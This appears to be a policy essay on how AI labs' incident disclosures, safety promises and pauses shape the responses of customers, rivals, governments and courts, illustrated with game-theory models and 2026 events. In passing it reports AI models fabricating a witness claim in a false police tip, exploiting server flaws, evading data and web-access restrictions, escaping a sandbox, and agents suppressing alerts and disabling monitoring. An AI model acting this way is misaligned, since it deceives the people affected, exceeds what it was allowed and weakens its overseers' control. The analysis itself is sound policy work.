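Without audits, both labs publish only the good result. With audits, the lab with a poor reputation publishes both results, and the lab with a good reputation publishes nothing. The campaigners have made the first lab more honest but the second less informative. The second lab can stay silent because its reputation keeps customers from assuming the worst. They might eventually grow suspicious, but that could take a long time if the lab often has nothing to report.

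Labs can also protect themselves by promising less. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation. The law requires labs to follow safety plans they write themselves, which the watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, called a very low bar. But a lab that made fewer specific promises in its plan would have been harder to accuse.

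### Why a good name can raise the price of honesty

Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied product recalls in the US car industry from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with good reputations suffered a larger market penalty after a recall than carmakers with poor ones. People expected more of the reputable carmakers, so a defect disappointed them more.

Bayes' rule explains only some of this. Suppose observers are 90% sure that one lab is careful and 50% sure that another is, and each lab has an incident. If such an incident is three times as likely at a careless lab as at a careful one, confidence in the more trusted lab falls 15 points, to 75%, and confidence in the other falls 25 points, to 25%. But if the incident is 20 times as likely at a careless lab, the more trusted lab loses more. Confidence in it falls 59 points, to 31%, while confidence in the other falls 45 points, to 5%.

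The two labs may also have different kinds of customers. Those who insist on being at least 80% sure will leave the first lab even after the milder incident. The second lab can't lose them because they were never its customers.

A good name raises both K, the lab's loss from admitting a failure, and L, its loss if it is caught hiding one. The lab loses K for certain if it declares, but loses L only with probability q if it hides, so at q = 0.2, L has to rise five times as much as K to keep the incentive to declare equally strong. If a good name raises K from 50 to 80 and L from 300 to 360, the average loss from hiding rises only from 60 to 72. Hiding now loses the lab less than declaring, so a lab that would have declared the trigger has a reason to hide it.

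Cars are an imperfect comparison because a faulty brake endangers the car's buyer, while an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers may not harm the lab's customers. Customers may therefore punish a lab less than drivers punish a carmaker, though recruits and governments may punish it more.

### What Anthropic's candour cost in October

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. The paper described Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on their own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic did not name any of the organisations, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

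Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

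The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," and the headline of Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) included their reminder that such cases involve grieving families. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days it took to tell the police. The model submitted the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its own logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

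The police had good reason to complain about slow detection. But Anthropic would probably have escaped this criticism if it had never searched its logs, because the email notification of the tip had gone to spam.

Because the tip had gone unnoticed, q was low, and Anthropic could quite possibly have kept quiet. Its disclosure is real evidence of candour, but self-interest may also have played a part. A cover-up would have looked terrible after the Hugging Face affair, METR was already receiving some of the company's records, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

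Anthropic's candour was soon used in a lawsuit. In November four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions the false police report and an AI agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups also cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. They accept these warnings and conclude that the companies "must be stopped."

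The clearest harm to Anthropic from its candour was embarrassment and some useful quotations for its opponents. The groups sued five companies over the dangers of frontier AI in general, so Anthropic would probably have been a defendant whatever it had published in October. Its shares began trading on schedule a week later.

### OpenAI's own words in California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the company's safety statements against it. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it described robust monitoring and secure test environments. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has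 yet tested these allegations.

Florida had used the same tactic in June. Its complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026).

Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years, which supports his argument that it should have foreseen this one. He cites the company's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds two published examples: a report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research in November finding that models become harder to supervise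 as they become more capable.

Saying less would not necessarily have protected OpenAI, because Bonta also faults it for withholding information. He alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, finds this especially damaging and argues that if it is true, OpenAI can hardly be sincere when it writes publicly about the importance of transparency.

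OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has identified. If that is right, a lab could be worse off for describing a common problem in more detail than its competitors.

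The possible penalties may matter more for reassuring statements than for incident reports. Vinyas lists a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities, as well as repayment of profits and a court order to change the company's practices. Each entity would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers misled by a false assurance. Nobody knows yet how a court would count violations, but the penalty for a misleading assurance could grow with its audience.

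The suit gives labs reasons to be more careful about what they claim, and weaker reasons to hide incidents. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and told OpenAI, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided trouble by keeping its later research private. OpenAI's claims of strict control did far more than that research to expose it to a charge of deception. A lab can avoid that charge by monitoring its experiments as closely as it says it does, or by no longer making the claim. Dropping the claim is easier, and Lyon and Maxwell use their model to warn about that response.

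### Withholding details that would help attackers

Some secrecy protects the public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Their models had found weaknesses, which the companies had reported to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

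The formula describes a different kind of hiding, in which a lab avoids a pause or a scandal by concealing a dangerous test result. A lab that withholds a new attack on encryption gives up a chance to show off what its models can do, which makes its stated motive easier to believe. The two companies also told the public that the weaknesses exist, and told the government, which can do something about them. But ordinary readers still can't check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat.

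Other cases are less clear. Anthropic said it left the organisations in its October report unnamed partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. That is sensible, but leaving out details also made the report less embarrassing. However, Anthropic had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, so the people best placed to act on the information already had it.

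One way to tell the two kinds of secrecy apart is to check whether the lab has given the full facts to someone who can keep them confidential and has no stake in the lab's image. Fear of helping attackers can justify leaving a working exploit out of a public report. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the number and nature of incidents from an investigator, as Bonta accuses OpenAI of doing.

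## Predicting how rival labs respond

A lab that publishes the conditions under which it would pause development also tells its rivals when it will stop. A rival that believes the promise must decide whether to slow down too or use the time to get ahead. The better the lab's reputation, the more confidently the rival can plan either response.

### When caution spreads and when it invites a challenge

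Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) introduced the terms economists use for these two responses. Two labs' caution is a strategic complement if more caution from one makes extra caution more profitable for the other, and a strategic substitute if it makes extra caution less profitable. If a and b are the two labs' levels of caution and π is the rival's profit, ∂²π/∂a∂b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. A competitor's pause may raise the rival's total profit in either case, so total profit can't be used to tell them apart.

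In the invented example below, caution is a complement. Each cell gives the lab's payoff and then the rival's.

| | Rival goes fast | Rival goes slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab goes fast | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Lab goes slowly | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Neither lab wants to be the only one going slowly, so if each expects the other to go fast, both go fast and get a payoff of 2. If one lab promises to go slowly and the rival knows it will keep that promise, the rival can get 3 by going fast or 4 by going slowly. The rival therefore goes slowly too, and both labs get 4.

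Now suppose the rival is behind and would lose a straight race.

| | Rival goes fast | Rival goes slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab goes fast | 3, −1 | 4, 1 |
| Lab goes slowly | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

Without a promise, the lab races and the rival holds back to save money. If the lab promises to go slowly, the rival gets a payoff of 4 by racing and only 2 by holding back, so it races. The lab's payoff falls from 4 to 1. One lab is still racing, but now it is the rival, which may be the more careless of the two.

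Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) worked out when a firm should commit itself to competing less aggressively. If firms' actions are strategic complements, the commitment helps, because rivals will compete less aggressively in return. If they are strategic substitutes, the firm should avoid looking less aggressive, because rivals will take advantage. A lab with a reputation for caution can't easily choose which of these situations it is in.

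### A model in which rivals slow down

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the best recent argument that caution spreads. In its model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

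A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces their main results. Every lab has the same budget and chooses the best split between speed and safety given what the others do. A lab's chance of winning the race to AGI is its share of total spending on speed. The winner gets 100, unless its AGI causes a catastrophe, in which case nobody gets the prize and every lab loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if the winner spent its whole budget on speed and 25% if it spent half.

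| Number of labs | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 62% | 31% | −24 |

Labs move faster when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to beat and a smaller share of the prize to lose by being careless. With more than three labs, every lab expects AGI to leave it worse off, yet all of them keep racing. If one of five labs quit, its expected payoff would fall from −14 to −29, because it would give up its chance of the prize while the other four could still cause the catastrophe.

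Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point where the expected payoff turns negative the critical market size. This threshold also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the threshold and raises the risk when the number is above it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

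In the two-lab case, suppose one lab convincingly commits to spending only 30% of its budget on speed. Its rival's best response is to cut its own share from 40% to 36%. The rival is already the favorite, so extra speed improves its chances less than before. It is also now more likely than the committed lab to cause the catastrophe, which gives it more reason to be careful. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 17%. The committed lab's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises to 28.

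The rival gains more from the promise than the lab that makes it, so each lab would rather the other made it. The committed lab can also cut its speed budget too far. At 10%, its payoff would drop to 18, less than it had without any promise.

An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), points the same way. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and s is the probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, n teams each choose

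s = μ/(n·e), up to a maximum of 1,

where e measures how much a team hates losing to another team. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five choose 0.2. But if one of two teams is certain to choose 0.7, the equations imply that the other will raise its own level to about 0.62.

Both models assume the rival believes that the danger is real and that its own choices affect that danger. A rival that thinks AGI is perfectly safe would spend everything on speed no matter what the careful lab promised.

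### Models in which rivals race anyway

Many people in the industry describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the phrase in July 2026 and noted that the lab employees petitioning for a slowdown had acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Researchers at the think tank RAND have modelled a race between two countries in the same way.

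In a true prisoner's dilemma, the rival races whether or not a lab promises caution, so the cautious lab loses ground. This conclusion depends on how the model treats the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that if a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, it doesn't affect either side's choice between racing and waiting. Suppose a lab thinks that AGI carries a 20% risk whether it or its rival builds it. The risk lowers the value of both outcomes by the same amount, so the lab compares them only by who gets the prize.

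Firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model also face a shared catastrophe, but the risk still affects their choices because each firm can reduce it by spending more on safety. Whether a rival responds to caution may therefore depend on whether its managers think safety work is effective. Managers have a reason to slow down if they think careful engineering can prevent a disaster, but will race if they think nothing can.

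*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and ignore the chance that their own racing will cause the other side to race. If the opponent's choice depends on yours, racing is not automatically the better option.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, each lab's bearing only some of the harm it risks, and the contest to be first. A rival's promise to slow down can ease only the contest, which is a reason to expect a modest response even where one lab's caution encourages caution in others, as in the fall from 40% to 36%.

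### What a lab close behind would do

Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a careful lab's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which such a company would at least join a pause that bound everyone. He doesn't see the race as mainly a coordination problem, so he doubts that better promises between labs would solve it. He says that this could change, and he hasn't named the companies.

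His claim is plausible for a company that is losing. Economists have long known from models of patent races that a company far enough behind may give up. If the leader then pauses, that company has a reason to try again, as in the second payoff table.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the firms can see each other's progress and respond to it.

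Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and 2% if they slow down to keep pace with safety research, and they discount future profits at 10% a year. Slowing down is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + λ), where λ is the annual risk of disaster. If that risk is 1%, racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit and both firms prefer it, but at 5% it is worth only 9.1 times. Both would prefer to slow down together if the risk were above 2%.

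Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. A credible promise would be most useful at these levels, because it could change those expectations.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. A lab that speeds up when the leader pauses might therefore be acting just as a cooperative rival would.

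A rival's behavior after it catches up would show whether Karnofsky or the optimists are right. If the rival slows down, the pause has worked, even though it looked like a failure until then. If the rival keeps going at full speed and takes the lead, Karnofsky is right about that company. Someone judging a promise should watch when the rival starts its next large training run and how much computing it assigns to it, because public statements are easy to change.

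Secrecy makes it hard to observe how rival labs respond. Labs use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this delay, the harder it is to sustain pacing, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's ability. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond afterwards, so a team mainly uses the information to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to win. Real labs can change course from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide here.

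### Google before ChatGPT

By 2021 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that could hold open-ended conversations. According to a 2023 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public, but executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

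Google had held back its own chatbot partly because of concern for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that mistakes could do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. Anthropic had also chosen not to release the first version of Claude, which it had trained by spring 2022.

Neither company's restraint held OpenAI back. Once ChatGPT became popular, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard's promotional material contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public the following month.

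Google's caution didn't make OpenAI more cautious, and Google itself became bolder in response to OpenAI. A careful lab that leads the field can also make its rivals bolder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, though Anthropic could encourage that copying from second place too.

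The Google episode is weak evidence of how rivals respond to a safety promise. Google never publicly committed to holding its chatbots back, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it to do so. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Google was also protecting its image and its search business, not trying to avert a catastrophe that OpenAI feared too. A lab that holds back quietly can lose its lead without giving rivals a reason to hold back as well.

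### Promises that depend on competitors

Several labs have tried to protect themselves by adding clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks. The clauses differ in what a rival must do to trigger them and in how far the lab may then lower its own standards.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

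The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework say that some precautions are worth much less to society unless every relevant lab takes them. They present these precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and say that Google's adoption may depend on whether others adopt something similar. They set no minimum comparable to OpenAI's.

The trigger in Meta's 2025 framework is whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not count as a danger if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one.

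In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework, separating what the company will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do together. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. *Time* reported that the new version also commits the company to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This conditional delay resembles Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, in which only the leader pauses.

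If an equally dangerous model is already available, a lab that pauses alone might achieve nothing and could hand the market to the least careful lab. This is the case for clauses that free a lab from its promise in that situation. But these clauses also let one careless lab free all the others from their promises. If a lab has eight rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, there is a 57% chance that at least one will.

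Two labs with such clauses can also lower their standards step by step without either intending it. Suppose each blocks 90% of attempts to misuse its model and may lower that figure as long as it stays one point above its competitor. Each underestimates the other by five points, perhaps because it knows its own safeguards better. The first lab thinks its rival blocks 85%, so it drops to 86%. The rival thinks the first lab now blocks 81%, so it drops to 82%. After another round, they block 78% and 74%, and each still believes it is more careful than the other.

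If each lab knew the other's true figure, neither would lower its standard, because staying a point above 90% would mean raising it. The standards fall because each lab underestimates the other's figure by more than that one-point margin. OpenAI's requirement to share supporting information is therefore important, and it would work better if a competitor or an outside tester could dispute the comparison.

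Clauses can also raise standards. If each lab promises to match the best safeguards that a competitor has demonstrated, one lab's improvement from 90% to 95% raises the others to 95% too. A promise to adopt a precaution only if others do is less dependable, because every lab may wait for another to start, and the precaution may never be adopted even if all of them want it. One lab can end the wait by going first, or the labs can agree on a date to adopt it.

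### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Johnson reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

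Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), considers a six-week pause in pretraining substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the pause could use up about half of its lead.

According to Rojas, the more than 100 technical staff Anthropic moved to safety work came from teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model learns from rewards) and running finished models. Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait longer, for 60 to 90 days,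 to keep AI from accelerating its own development too quickly.

Investors seemed unworried, since the shares rose that day. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real or just a gap between training runs, during which Anthropic could use its computers to refine models it had already pretrained. Another replied that if the delay were a deception, such a public statement would make a whistleblower more likely to come forward. Evaluators with the sort of access Anthropic has promised could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

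### How OpenAI and others responded

OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued labs need shared rules so that cautious ones aren't left behind. The post didn't specify a first limit or who would enforce one.

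That is a proposal to slow down together, not a decision to match another lab's delay. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms can have a selfish reason to support common rules, because such rules relieve the pressure to cut corners to keep up. So a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still decline to go first.

But OpenAI had slowed its training before Anthropic's delay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an enclosed test environment. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". So Anthropic's delay can't have caused OpenAI's main slowdown. OpenAI's slowdown might instead have influenced Anthropic, which gave up less by waiting because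 its closest competitor had recently lost time too.

The two labs may also have had little influence on each other. Both had found their models breaking into outside systems that summer, and alarm at this would produce similar delays even if neither lab cared what the other did.

Other leaders have said they support slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh record that after Amodei's September essay, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all spoke in favor of pacing. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman also discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff that month. Siddiqui thought that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. The Information made a similar judgement in October in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, as Altman took employees through three proposals. Statements like these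 are weak evidence that rivals will follow, because a lab that planned to exploit a competitor's pause would also have good reason to praise pausing.

Anthropic wants its rivals to follow but isn't prepared to go much further without them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the company for not adopting the 60 to 90 days on its own. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

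The best defence of Anthropic's position is that rivals might handle the technology worse. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with an 80% chance that things go well if a careful lab builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those figures, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome unless it changes what the others do. If a worldwide stop would raise the chance to 95%, the lab should stop only if it thinks its rivals are at least 57% likely to follow, since 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% is about 80%.

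If the gap between careful and careless labs is smaller, with an 80% chance of success versus 75%, the lab needs only a 25% chance that its rivals will follow. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and critics like Häggström therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which the company is badly placed to judge impartially.

### Why the estimated effects differ so much

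The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time Anthropic's measures would gain, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The waiting-period figures assume that labs follow the rule the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

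| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
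| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A six-week delay produces a net slowdown of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use the better methods it has discovered since November, so the new model makes up much of the lost time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low.

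The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows research. AI models do a growing share of that research, so a lab that can't use its newest model works more slowly for two weeks, which also delays the next model. These delays add up, so the rule postpones superintelligence by more than it postpones the automation of AI research, an earlier milestone.

The waits delay superintelligence by less than their combined length, because a lab can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes six more generations of models and no work during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that. They also find diminishing returns from longer waits, since a 60-day wait is about 4.3 times as long as a 14-day one but delays superintelligence only about 3.4 times as much.

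All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and those for the 60–90-day wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The figures also don't measure everything Anthropic wanted from its delay, such as better protection against theft of the model's weights, which could be worth having even if it postponed nothing.

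Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay, because it may be very substantial for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A rival that matched the delay would therefore give up much of its competitive position while giving the world very little extra time. Copying the 14-day rule would slow the race more, but competitors would find compliance much harder to check, because they can see when a lab releases a model but not which model its researchers are using.

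## Predicting how governments and campaigners respond

Governments and campaigners don't compete with a lab, but they may want to change what it does, and they can make specific demands about a limit it has published. An official can tell a lab to delete two published prohibitions by a set date, whereas a vague commitment to responsible use contains nothing specific to delete. A lab that depends on that official for contracts or licences may find it hard to refuse.

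Economists use the term "hold-up" for cases where one side invests in a relationship and the other then uses that investment to extract better terms. Suppose a lab spends 50 adapting its models for a government and expects to earn 80 from the work. Before spending the money, the lab would turn down any deal that required concessions costing more than 30. Once it has spent the 50 and can't recover it, the lab would accept concessions costing almost 80 rather than leave, so a government that waits until then can demand much more.

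### When refusing pays

A lab that cares only about money will refuse a demand if the sanction (S) costs it less than giving way now (G) plus the further demands that yielding would invite. If those demands would cost F in each later period, the lab refuses if

S < G + δF/(1 − δ).

With G = 10, the lab refuses if the sanction costs less than:

| Cost of further demands per period | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
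| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 34 | 16 |

A patient lab that expects many more demands will accept a sanction of 60 to avoid a concession that would mean a loss of only 10, while an impatient lab will make the concession.

The number of further demands depends on what later challengers learn. The chain-store argument of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts applies here, with officials in place of firms entering a market. Suppose an official gains 3 if a lab gives way and loses 7 in a public quarrel if it refuses. The official will make a demand only if the chance of a refusal is below 30%. Suppose also that officials think there is a 20% chance that the lab never gives way, and that an ordinary lab refuses one demand in ten. The chance of a refusal is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, so the first official makes the demand.

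If the lab refuses, the probability that it never yields rises to 0.20/0.28, or 71%, and the next official leaves it alone. If it yields, officials know it is an ordinary lab and expect it to yield nine times out of ten.

This works against a series of separate officials who each want an easy win, but it can fail against one powerful official who comes back every period and has a reputation for toughness to protect. Suppose a defence ministry buys from many suppliers. Losing the lab's model would lower the ministry's payoff by 30, but backing down would encourage ten other suppliers to ask for limits that each lower it by 4, or 40 in total. The ministry would rather lose the model, and it has a reason to keep punishing the lab while the other suppliers are watching. At δ = 0.9, a sanction that lowers the lab's payoff by 20 every period adds up to a loss of 200, far more than the 64 the lab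 was willing to bear.

Kreps and Wilson also studied a version in which each side might be tough. Both may then keep fighting, each hoping the other will give up first, and they can lose more in the fight than the original demand was worth. Refusing also achieves little if a government can legally take what it wants.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic faced such an opponent in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, offered special models for national security work and won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

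In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other federal agencies. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits.

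Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic feared that the full sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the agreement.

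Other labs were more accommodating. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Whoever was right, the Pentagon had much less to lose by punishing Anthropic because it had a ready substitute. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

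### The case for each side

The government argued that elected officials and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses takes some of that power. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology as an operational risk, even if the supplier never intends sabotage. This is the hold-up problem with the roles reversed, because a military that has built its operations around a model depends on the company behind it. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly accept having to call a supplier for an exception to a limit, but Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to do so in real time.

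Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI makes possible. It had no technical way to enforce the limits because it couldn't see how the department used its models or switch them off. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it.

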